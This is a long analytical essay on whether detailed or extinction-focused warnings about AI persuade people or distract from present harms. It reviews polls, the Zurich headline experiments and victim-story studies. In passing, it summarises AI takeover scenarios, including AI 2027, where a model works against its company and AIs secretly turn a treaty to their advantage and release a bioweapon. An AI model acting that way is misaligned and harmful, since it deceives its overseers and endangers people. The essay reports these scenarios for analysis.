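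A more detailed warning could answer some of the other objections. A date might sway someone who thinks AI is not a threat yet, and a mechanism might sway someone who believes that programs only do what their programmers want. But the objections about control, capability and bodies came from at most about 14% of those who disagreed. The 23.4% who simply denied that AI would cause extinction are harder to predict, because a detailed scenario might persuade them or might strike them as science fiction. Rethink Priorities considered it unclear whether warnings that mention extinction are more or less persuasive than warnings about severe harm in general.

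Two years later, the US public had not adopted the comparison with nuclear war. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US citizens picked up to three likely causes of human extinction. Of these, 55% chose nuclear war, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. This is a harder test than the earlier polls, because picking AI used up one of a respondent's three choices.

### Does talk of extinction distract, and whom does it serve?

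Other critics were more concerned with the statement's political effects than with whether it persuaded people. In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. It called stories about existential risk "fearmongering" and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them.

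Alex Hanna, who studies the labour behind AI systems, and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2024). They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care, and they accuse corporate laboratories of steering regulators away from these harms and towards imaginary scenarios. They also argue that language models cannot reason, but AI systems have since shown that they can win the International Mathematical Olympiad and have contributed new results in theoretical physics. Even if models can reason, warnings of extinction could still distract from present harms, and researchers in Zurich have tested whether they do by showing people headlines about one or the other.

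Whether extinction talk serves the industry is harder to test. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the fullest case that it does. He heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns against harm from automated decisions. He recounts how American tobacco executives met in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by talking up future dangers, which makes present ones look small and makes the companies seem like the only ones able to control what they create.

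Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. He points to US and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 that don't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, echoed the Center for AI Safety's statement in a speech and then praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This is suggestive, but ChatGPT came out between the 2021 documents and the speech, and politicians could have changed their minds because the technology had changed. He also attributes the statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although a nonprofit published it and most of the signatories did not run AI companies. A warning that is convenient for a company can also still be correct.

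Many people who fear extinction from AI deny that society must choose between preventing it and reducing current harms. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the harms AI is already causing. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction. But the 22-word statement included none of this, and most people probably never read the press release.

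Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, answered *Nature* directly in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The title refers to a rule of risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price recalls the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough standard, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

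People who want to set the danger aside must therefore be almost certain that it is negligible, while people who want to study it need only show that it might not be. One objection is that someone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster, however improbable. Price replies that the probabilities in this debate are far from tiny. In a 2023 survey, the median answer of 1,321 AI researchers was a 5% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, which is 500,000 times Price's aviation figure.

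Price's rule is a good argument that the risk deserves attention, even if nobody can describe how extinction would happen. It doesn't determine how much attention, or which laws to pass. It also depends on the experts' probabilities being informative, and a sceptic can reply that people who can't describe a route to extinction are guessing. Price answers that risk managers always have to work with rough, contested estimates, but describing a route would answer the sceptic more directly.

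### Two detailed scenarios

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. The project is a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American AI company, and its Chinese rival. These are some of the main events, up to the worse of its two endings:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI speeds up OpenBrain's research on better algorithms by 50% |
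| Early 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's most advanced model |
| March 2027 | AI can do the work of the best human programmers in AI research, only faster |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower leaks a memo with evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against the company |
| December 2027 | AI far surpasses the best humans at every mental task |
| 2028 | Robots build more robots, and the US and China make a deal that their AIs secretly turn to their own advantage |
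| 2030 | The AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon |

After the leak, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the other ending they slow down, and OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI just in time.

*AI 2027* has two of the four features of a concrete description, a mechanism and nearness in time. It has no precedent, and its victims are humanity in general. In its scenario, it takes a leaked memo, not argument alone, to set off a massive public backlash against AI, after which 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

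*AI 2027* is written as a story because its authors found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". Concrete predictions let critics identify what they disagree with, and let everyone check later who was right. The authors also had persuasion in mind. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument, and that *AI 2027* had this effect to a good extent. This is his impression, not a measurement. The blogger Scott Alexander also rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which Lifland thinks contributed a great deal to the project's success. If *AI 2027* persuaded more people than a plain warning would have, the quality of its prose could be the reason.

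In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to AI 2027 to prevent misunderstandings about the date in its title. The authors had considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The one-sentence warning from 2023 gave no date, so it can't be wrong about timing.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, followed in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superhuman AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their central claim is that anyone who builds superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI named Sable. AI in Context, which made a video version, mentions in *Differences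 between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Sable starts out working on a large set of maths problems and that the story leads to a pandemic in several waves.

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they told a story. They think stories can convince people in ways that dry reasoning cannot, but they insist that theirs is not a prediction. Where they could, they included several options in the story to suggest that all of them end badly.

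Yudkowsky and Soares also defend mentioning extinction at all. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares rejects the advice to talk about job loss or AI-assisted terrorism instead. He writes that people notice when someone argues for a cause that is not their real concern, and that rules against deepfakes won't stop anyone from building superintelligence. This reverses the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He reports that elected officials have responded better to frank talk about superintelligence, though officials who agree to dinner with him may not be typical. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, quotes Yudkowsky as conceding that the approach may put some people off.

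Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, describes this in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* as a disagreement about public relations. One camp thinks that moderation preserves opportunities, while MIRI thinks that the public is tired of cautious messages and might respond to a blunt one. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile reply to the book, complains instead that it offers vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with parables, where readers would expect evidence. The complaints about vagueness and storytelling are compatible, because a story can describe in detail what an AI does while the reasons for expecting it to happen remain abstract.

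### One route and any route

Suppose a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence then has a probability of

0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%, although every step is more likely than not. People tend to miss this. In a well-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy, published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Those who read that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would break down gave a probability roughly three times as high as those who read only about the breakdown. The invasion supplied a reason, which made the story more convincing and less likely to come true.

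Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a few plausible choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, and that he would give the specific goals the AIs have in the scenario perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. Choosing the most likely event for each month would not make a scenario realistic. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any single month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of five years without any such event is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%. A realistic scenario therefore has to include some unlikely events, and critics can attack each of them.

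Vague descriptions also bias people's estimates, but downward. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, holds that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event it describes. A broad description such as "death from natural causes" brings only some of the possibilities to mind. When researchers ask about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, people's estimates add up to more than others give for the broad description. By the same logic, listing several ways AI could cause extinction should raise the probability people assign to it. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing atypical examples can lower the estimate, so a warning that describes a far-fetched route to extinction might be less convincing than one that describes none.

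The chance of extinction by any route can be much higher than the chance of one particular route. Suppose there are four independent routes, each with the same five steps at 70%. The probability that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.7⁵)⁴ ≈ 0.52.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can be fairly sure who will win.

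But routes to extinction by AI are not independent. They share premises, for instance that someone builds an AI far more capable than humans and that its goals conflict with ours. If two of the five steps are common to all four routes, the result is

0.7² × (1 − (1 − 0.7³)⁴) ≈ 0.40.

Adding more routes can never raise this above 0.7², or 49%. The numbers are invented, but the limit is real, and the serious disagreement is about that limit. A review in Lawfare argues that the book's thesis depends on three unsettled questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Another story about how the AI wins helps answer the second question but does little to answer the first.

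If a detailed warning makes people think extinction is more likely, that alone does not show whether their judgement has improved. They may be giving too much weight to one vivid scenario, or considering possibilities they had overlooked.

### What happened when people read or heard more

In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, 97 people read about catastrophic AI risks. They came to see AI's effect on society more negatively, but it is unclear whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI. Their views on whether AI will replace human workers barely changed. A long warning can make readers more negative about AI in general without clearly convincing them of the specific danger it describes.

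Their main finding is that human-like wording makes almost no difference. *AI 2027* uses such wording when it says that Agent-4 "likes succeeding at tasks", with an apology for making it sound human. Such phrases probably have little effect by themselves.

The survey at Harvard on 11 March 2026 covered the book's argument itself. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then spoke for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes. Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from broad ranges, so a small shift in answers could move the median a lot. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and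 54 of the 89 did not change their answer.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Perhaps the experts already knew the arguments or gave more weight to Kestin's counterarguments. But the groups were so small that both patterns could easily look different at the next event.

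The survey has larger problems too. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement before Soares spoke. There was no control group, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions twice or from feeling that a higher number was expected. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who were unimpressed left early, the remaining 89 responses overstate how persuasive the event was. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. The results suggest that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, but they don't show whether the argument's level of detail contributed to the change.

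Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, came closer to comparing kinds of message in a pilot study that gave each of 100 people one of four short texts. One reported that experts are worried, much as the Center for AI Safety's statement does. Another explained how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, with examples such as a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. The other two were an analogy for superintelligence and a story in which humans gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they were more in favour of regulation.

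Those percentages probably overstate the texts' effect. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, and Wilson asked people how the reading had affected them instead of measuring their views before and after. Twenty of the participants were also friends and family.

On average, the story raised concern and support for regulation the most, and the text about literal goals raised them the least. Both explain how AI could go wrong, so if the gap is real, it is better evidence for storytelling than for stating a mechanism. But the gap may well not be real, because each text had only 25 readers and the differences among the four were not statistically significant. For support for regulation, they were about as large as chance alone would produce on average. Wilson's effect sizes measure how much the four texts differed from one another, so they can't show whether any of them worked, although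 he reads them as evidence that the texts had a moderate impact on people.

None of these three studies gave one group a bare warning of extinction and another group the same warning with an explanation of how it could happen. Campaigners' message tests don't make this comparison either. They compare extinction with other topics, and it tends to rank low. If the differences in concern between Wilson's texts are real and as large as they appeared, a repeat study would need a little over 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting them. If the differences are half as large, it would need more than 800.

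## Headlines about extinction or present harms: the Zurich experiments

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is partly a claim about how such talk affects individual people's views, which researchers can test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, describe three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They found that headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but found no consistent sign that the headlines made present harms seem less serious.

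### The design

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered each experiment and randomly assigned people to one of four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text. Another read five about present harms, a third read five about the benefits of AI, and the control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the sets would differ in content but not in tone.

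| | Date in 2024 | Participants | Main ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 in the US | All three |

The researchers recruited all participants through Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and let nobody take part twice. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 750 people in the first two studies and 1,200 in the third, which is large for this kind of research.

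Hoes and Gilardi changed their rating questions after Study 1 because they came to doubt the first one. They had asked people how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Someone who thinks AI could design a plague, but doubts that it ever will, has no good way to answer that. Hoes and Gilardi also suspected that people were mixing in how bad the problem would be. So in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within the next ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. In Study 3 they asked a new sample all three questions, to replicate the earlier results and to see whether people answered the three differently.

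### Present harms seem likelier

In Study 3, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and rated present harms as more likely. This was true in all four groups, including the one that had just read about extinction. Participants rated the two kinds of harm about equally on impact.

The impact result is odd, since extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps people give middling scores to outcomes they can't take seriously, or perhaps "significant" is too weak to distinguish extinction from a serious problem.

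In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks, but none of the three ratings measured worry. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to this in a 2025 reply, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. He pointed out that people had only called existential harm less likely, which is reasonable when present harms are already happening. People can worry more about a small chance of cancer than about a cold they are sure to catch.

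The control group also gave present harms higher ratings, without reading any headlines, so the contrast in ratings is not evidence for concrete messages. The university's announcement makes it sound like such evidence by describing it as a contrast between abstract scenarios and specific, tangible problems. Comparing the effects of the two sets of headlines would not isolate concreteness either, because the headlines also differ in topic, severity and nearness in time.

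### What the existential headlines changed

Hoes and Gilardi report these effects for the headlines about existential risk, compared with no headlines. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
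| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
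| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing existential harm. The average rating rose by 0.25 points, which is a fair amount for five headlines and equivalent to one reader in four moving up one point while the others did not change. On the ten-point scale, the rise was proportionally only about half as big.

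The article reports no such effect for the likelihood or impact of existential harm. Its claim that these headlines increase concern about catastrophe therefore depends on the capability question, which is awkward because Hoes and Gilardi had come to doubt that question.

The effects on present harms were inconsistent. In Study 1, the existential headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms. Worry may spread from one danger to another, or a headline about a machine powerful enough to end humanity may simply make AI seem capable of almost anything. In Study 2, the headlines led people to consider present harms somewhat more likely but less significant. Study 3 found neither of these changes.

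### Correcting for 69 hypotheses

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses: 18 in the first study, 27 in the second and 24 in the third. Testing that many creates a problem even for honest researchers. Suppose the headlines had no effect on anything. With 69 independent tests, three or four would still be expected to come out significant, and the probability of at least one false alarm would be

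1 − 0.95⁶⁹ ≈ 0.97.

The real tests are not independent, since the same people answered several questions, but the danger is similar, so the table has a second column of adjusted p-values. The crudest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi must have used a milder one, because theirs raised 0.45 only to 0.67.

An adjustment like this guards against reporting effects that aren't there, which is the right precaution for a researcher who hopes to find an effect. Here, the main conclusion is that an effect is absent, and the adjustment makes that conclusion easier to reach. The clearest example is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms, which is the effect the critics predicted. Its p-value is below 0.005 before the adjustment and 0.001 above the usual threshold for significance after it.

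A p-value of 0.051 is almost the same evidence as one of 0.049. The better reason to doubt the fall is that Study 3, which was larger, found a small rise. No other team appears to have repeated the experiments, so Study 3 is still the best check on the other two.

The adjustment weakens the evidence for effects in the opposite direction just as much. Mowshowitz looked at the published charts and wrote that information about existential risk seemed to "clearly increase" concern about present harms. Of the six estimates in the table that could support this, only the one from Study 1 remains significant after adjustment.

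### How much distraction the experiments could have missed

The article reports "no consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a weaker claim than its title, that existential risk narratives "do not distract". In Study 3, the estimate for impact was a rise of 0.11 points with a p-value of 0.45, which implies a 95% margin of error of about 0.29. The true effect could therefore be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The Study 3 result for likelihood is also compatible with a fall of at most about 0.2 points. On a ten-point scale, these results rule out a large distraction but not a small one.

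Study 2 is still evidence, and averaging its result for impact with Study 3's gives an estimated fall of about 0.15 points, with a margin of about 0.2. That range includes no effect, but also a fall of about a third of a point. Such a fall would be roughly as big as the 0.31-point rise that the same headlines produced in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, on a scale of the same length. Five headlines are only a small exposure to alarming news, so any distraction they cause should also be small.

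Averaging the likelihood estimates in the same way gives a rise of about 0.2. Together, the two results hint that readers of existential headlines consider present harms slightly more common and slightly less important. They may consider them less important because someone who has just read about human extinction judges the significance of an impact by a different standard. Kayser-Bril argued something similar when he accused AI executives of making present dangers look small.

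The questionnaire may also explain why this effect didn't appear in Study 3. In Study 2 each person rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while in Study 3 everyone rated all of them. The control group in Study 3 therefore read several descriptions of catastrophe while answering, which could have given them the same standard of comparison. Study 2 also included British participants, unlike Study 3. But the effect in Study 2 is a single result that may have been a fluke, and an experiment designed to look for it would be more useful than further argument.

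### Petitions and policy

Hoes and Gilardi published no results for most of the 19 outcomes they measured. The unreported outcomes include support for a petition for responsible AI development and whether people signed one, both measured in Study 1, and support for AI governance and policies, which Study 2 added. The article lists these outcomes, and the data are in a public archive.

This limits what the experiments can show about support for regulation. The published results concern belief, and they are a poor basis for guessing the petition results. In the 63-country climate experiment, the intervention that strengthened belief most did not increase tree planting.

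Participants in Study 1 were also asked how important they thought other societal issues were. Their answers might have shown whether alarm about AI draws concern away from unrelated problems, but the article doesn't give those results either.

### Attention is scarce outside an experiment

Reading five headlines takes a minute or two, but most people who form a view about AI do it over months, and longer exposure might have a different effect. A Harvard audience raised its estimates of extinction risk after hearing an hour of argument about it, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured only opinions about existential risk, so it can't show whether those people came to care less about anything else. A commenter on Mowshowitz's reply suspected that the Zurich result holds for people with a superficial interest, but reported seeing committed members of each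 camp dismiss the other's concerns.

A survey also lets people rate each risk separately, so participants in the Zurich experiments could give high ratings to bias, job loss and extinction without choosing among them. They did rank outcomes by impact, and in Study 2 by likelihood as well, but ranking dangers is different from choosing which one to read about or raise with a politician.

Climate researchers have studied a similar question under the name "finite pool of worry", the idea that new worries push out old ones. Some found that worry about climate change fell in this way after the 2008 recession. In a harder test, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of pandemic lockdown. On three of four measures, respondents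 considered climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale.

The researchers also found that the share of geolocated British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. People's views on climate change hardly changed, even though they talked about it much less.

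A survey may not settle whether talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Stories about extinction could take over the news without changing people's opinions about biased algorithms, and an experiment like the Zurich one would find no distraction. Evensen and colleagues had no comparison group that didn't experience the pandemic, and they acknowledge that climate strikes and wildfires in the same months may have kept concern up. Even so, their results show that attention to an issue can change without a matching change in concern about it.

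Other psychologists expect worry about one problem to increase worry about others instead of reducing it. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* sets out both predictions for the pandemic's effect on views of air pollution, and describes earlier evidence as mixed. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Scott Alexander suggests that two worries can reinforce or displace each other, depending on how closely related they are. He notes that sports and fashion take up plenty of attention, yet people rarely urge others to worry about climate change instead.

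### Regulators, researchers and coalitions

Many critics were concerned about more than public opinion. An essay in Noema warned that the Center for AI Safety's statement could distract "regulators, the public and other AI researchers", but the Zurich experiments tested only members of the public.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the rest of the argument into steps. The argument is that talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, makes technology executives more prominent, and lets companies steer public discussion towards the future. A critic has to show that each of these happens, that talk of existential risk causes it, and that it takes effort away from present harms. According to the paper, executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well be a distraction. The claim that companies avoid the subject of present harms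 is less convincing, since their recent communications show strong concern about harms that could damage their brands. Experiments that show headlines to people on Prolific can't settle these questions about companies and executives.

The simplest trade-off between work on extinction and work on present harms is over money. A grant for work on extinction can't also pay for work on bias, however worried everyone is about both. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues for dealing with present harms first, partly because researchers' resources are limited. Mowshowitz accepts that a limited budget forces a choice, but thinks most measures against one kind of harm either help with the other or don't affect it.

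The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, responded to the paper by saying that he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't the reason. He thinks the fear of distraction has proved unfounded both for individual opinions and for the coalitions that lobby for laws. He says that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, safety campaigners and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work, despite their reluctance to cooperate. Mowshowitz thinks the association with AI ethics has instead hurt AI safety, by making "safety" a toxic word in the US administration and among many in Congress. Both know the field well, but these are impressions, and nobody has measured either effect.

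Campaigners have begun to use the Zurich result. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, calls it good news for a strategy of building public pressure around children, livelihoods and the environment, on the grounds that such concerns "stack". But that strategy depends on whether talk of present harms leaves concern about extinction intact, and the result need not hold in reverse, as another comment on Mowshowitz's reply pointed out. One of Hoes and Gilardi's groups read only about present harms, so their data could help answer this question, but their article doesn't report a test.

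## One victim or many: an experiment with stories of AI harm

Tabi Ward led a study of AI harm for an honours thesis. Unlike the Zurich experiments, it kept the subject fixed and had people read either about one person harmed by AI or statistics on the same harm. Those who read about one person were slightly more concerned afterwards, as the identifiable victim effect would predict. But that effect has held up poorly in recent replications, and psychologists disagree about its cause.

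### Four possible causes

After a toddler named Jessica McClure spent more than two days stuck in a well in 1987, Americans sent the family over $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that similar resources could save hundreds of children through preventive health care, yet it is hard to raise money for children nobody can identify. They proposed four possible reasons:

- Vividness: the public sees the child's picture and hears from the parents.
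- Certainty: the child will die unless someone acts, while a statistical death is only probable.
- Proportion: the child is the whole group at risk, so a rescue saves one out of one.
- Timing: the accident has already happened, which makes people think about blame.

They then wrote pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in one of these respects. In their first study, 86 people rated how important it was to act in each scenario:

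| Cause tested | Scenario that should matter more | Rated it higher | Rated the other higher | Rated both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | A crash victim with a job and family, not an anonymous one | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty | Ten certain deaths, not ten expected ones | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Proportion | Saving 25 people out of 25, not 25 out of 50,000 | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Timing | Someone already exposed to a pesticide, not someone about to be | 12 | 24 | 50 |

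Proportion was the only factor that also made a significant difference when another 41 people compared the scenarios side by side. In a second study, airport visitors read about someone trapped by an earthquake. Adding a name, a family and a photograph did not significantly change how much they cared, and those who saw the photograph cared least. Proportion again seemed to matter, though the evidence was weaker. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that proportion might explain the entire effect.

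That conclusion is stronger than the data support. As they acknowledge, a programme that saves 25 people out of 25 may sound more effective. The second study also had only about 40 people per version, too few to detect a modest effect of vividness. Still, *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people gave more when the victim had already been chosen, even without any personal details, so vivid detail can't be the only cause.

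If people respond to the proportion of a group that is harmed, a warning of extinction resembles a story about one child, because the whole group is harmed in both. Statistics about chatbot harm would have the least effect, since the victims are a small share of all users.

### The effect shrinks

The best-known evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), in which people donated more for one starving child than for millions of people in need. However, *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that the two appeals differed in other ways. Only the appeal for one child had a photograph, told a story and explained how the money would help. The other had bullet points about large populations.

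Hart and colleagues removed most of these differences. They showed 1,085 Americans an appeal about either "Rokia" or girls across Kenya, in otherwise identical words, and varied the picture separately. The number of victims made no significant difference to feelings, donations, willingness to volunteer or policy support. An earlier experiment with 924 people, about mothers living in poverty, gave the same result. In that experiment, participants were more willing to support policies that helped Americans than policies that helped Kenyans.

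Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), which combined the results of earlier studies, found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. That is a difference of roughly 0.1 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 1,600 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The effect was more reliable when, for example, people were asked to give money for a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the situation, but a warning about AI rarely meets all of these conditions.

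Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the experiment from *Sympathy and callousness* and found no effect. At the top of their 95% interval, the type of victim explains only 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. This is strong evidence against a large effect, but the interval still includes the small average correlation that Lee and Feeley found, 0.05, which corresponds to about 0.25% of the variation.

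Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis, correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to reach journals more often than null ones. The average correlation fell to 0.002, and the data fitted "no effect" about 15 times better than "some effect". *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the statistical method averages over several models, including ones that assume no effect, which pulls the estimate towards zero. This is a fair reason not to take 0.002 literally. But the meta-analysis also included a study of 12,802 people that found a correlation of just 0.004, and that result doesn't depend on the averaging.

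A related claim, that people help less as the number of victims grows, has somewhat more support. *Helping one or helping many?* found this pattern by combining 41 studies with 13,259 people in total. *Compassion Fade* describes a classic experiment that asked people to help pay for the treatment of either one sick child or eight. When the children were identified, one child caused more distress and compassion than eight. When researchers repeated the experiment with 1,835 Americans in 2019, the number of children made no significant difference, whether or not people saw names and pictures. But participants could pledge at most $5 of imaginary money, and many pledged the full amount, which may have hidden a small effect.

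### Ward's stories

Ward's team recruited 1,794 people from the US, the UK and Australia through Prolific. Each person read one short story about a harm such as facial-recognition bias, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed by AI. Every story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scope of the problem. The team drafted the stories with ChatGPT in 2023 and edited them to keep things like length and tone the same.

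Participants reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading, and it rose whichever story they read. Some of the increase could come from answering the same questions twice, but that can't explain the difference between the two versions, since everyone answered them twice.

The story with a single victim raised concern by 0.06 points more than the statistics did (p = 0.016, which implies a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.11). This is the average difference you would see if the story moved one reader in 17 up a point and everyone else answered as they would have after reading the statistics. The effect is probably real but small, so a campaigner who already has a good statistical message would gain little by replacing it with a story about one victim.

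The two versions also differed in ways other than whether the victim was identifiable. A story about one person has fewer victims than a statistical summary, and it has a plot and a setting, which the summary usually lacks. Editing for length and tone can't remove these differences, so Ward's experiment is better evidence for an effect of stories about individuals than for an effect of identifying the victim.

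The team offered the result as advice for people who want to raise concern about AI, but declined to judge whether raising it is good. They also warned that vivid stories can go too far, and suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have done so for nuclear power.

### Was vividness the cause?

Participants rated the one-victim stories as more vivid. (The team states the opposite in one chart caption, apparently by mistake, because the rest of their results would make little sense if it were true.) To test whether vividness explained the difference in concern, the team used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through a third variable and a part that does not.

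The method first estimates how much a one-victim story raises vividness. It then estimates how much concern rises with vividness among people who read the same version. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, and whatever remains is the direct effect:

total effect = indirect effect + direct effect
0.06 ≈ 0.04 + 0.02

The indirect effect was clearly different from zero but the direct effect was not, so the team concluded that vividness fully explained the difference. They also tested whether reading about one victim changed how controllable the risk seemed, but this explained almost none of the difference.

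"Fully" is too strong, because the direct effect has a margin of error of at least 0.05 and could be nearly zero or as large as the whole difference. A bigger problem is that the team randomly assigned the stories but not how vivid they were. People rated the vividness themselves, and whatever led them to give a high rating may also have made them worried.

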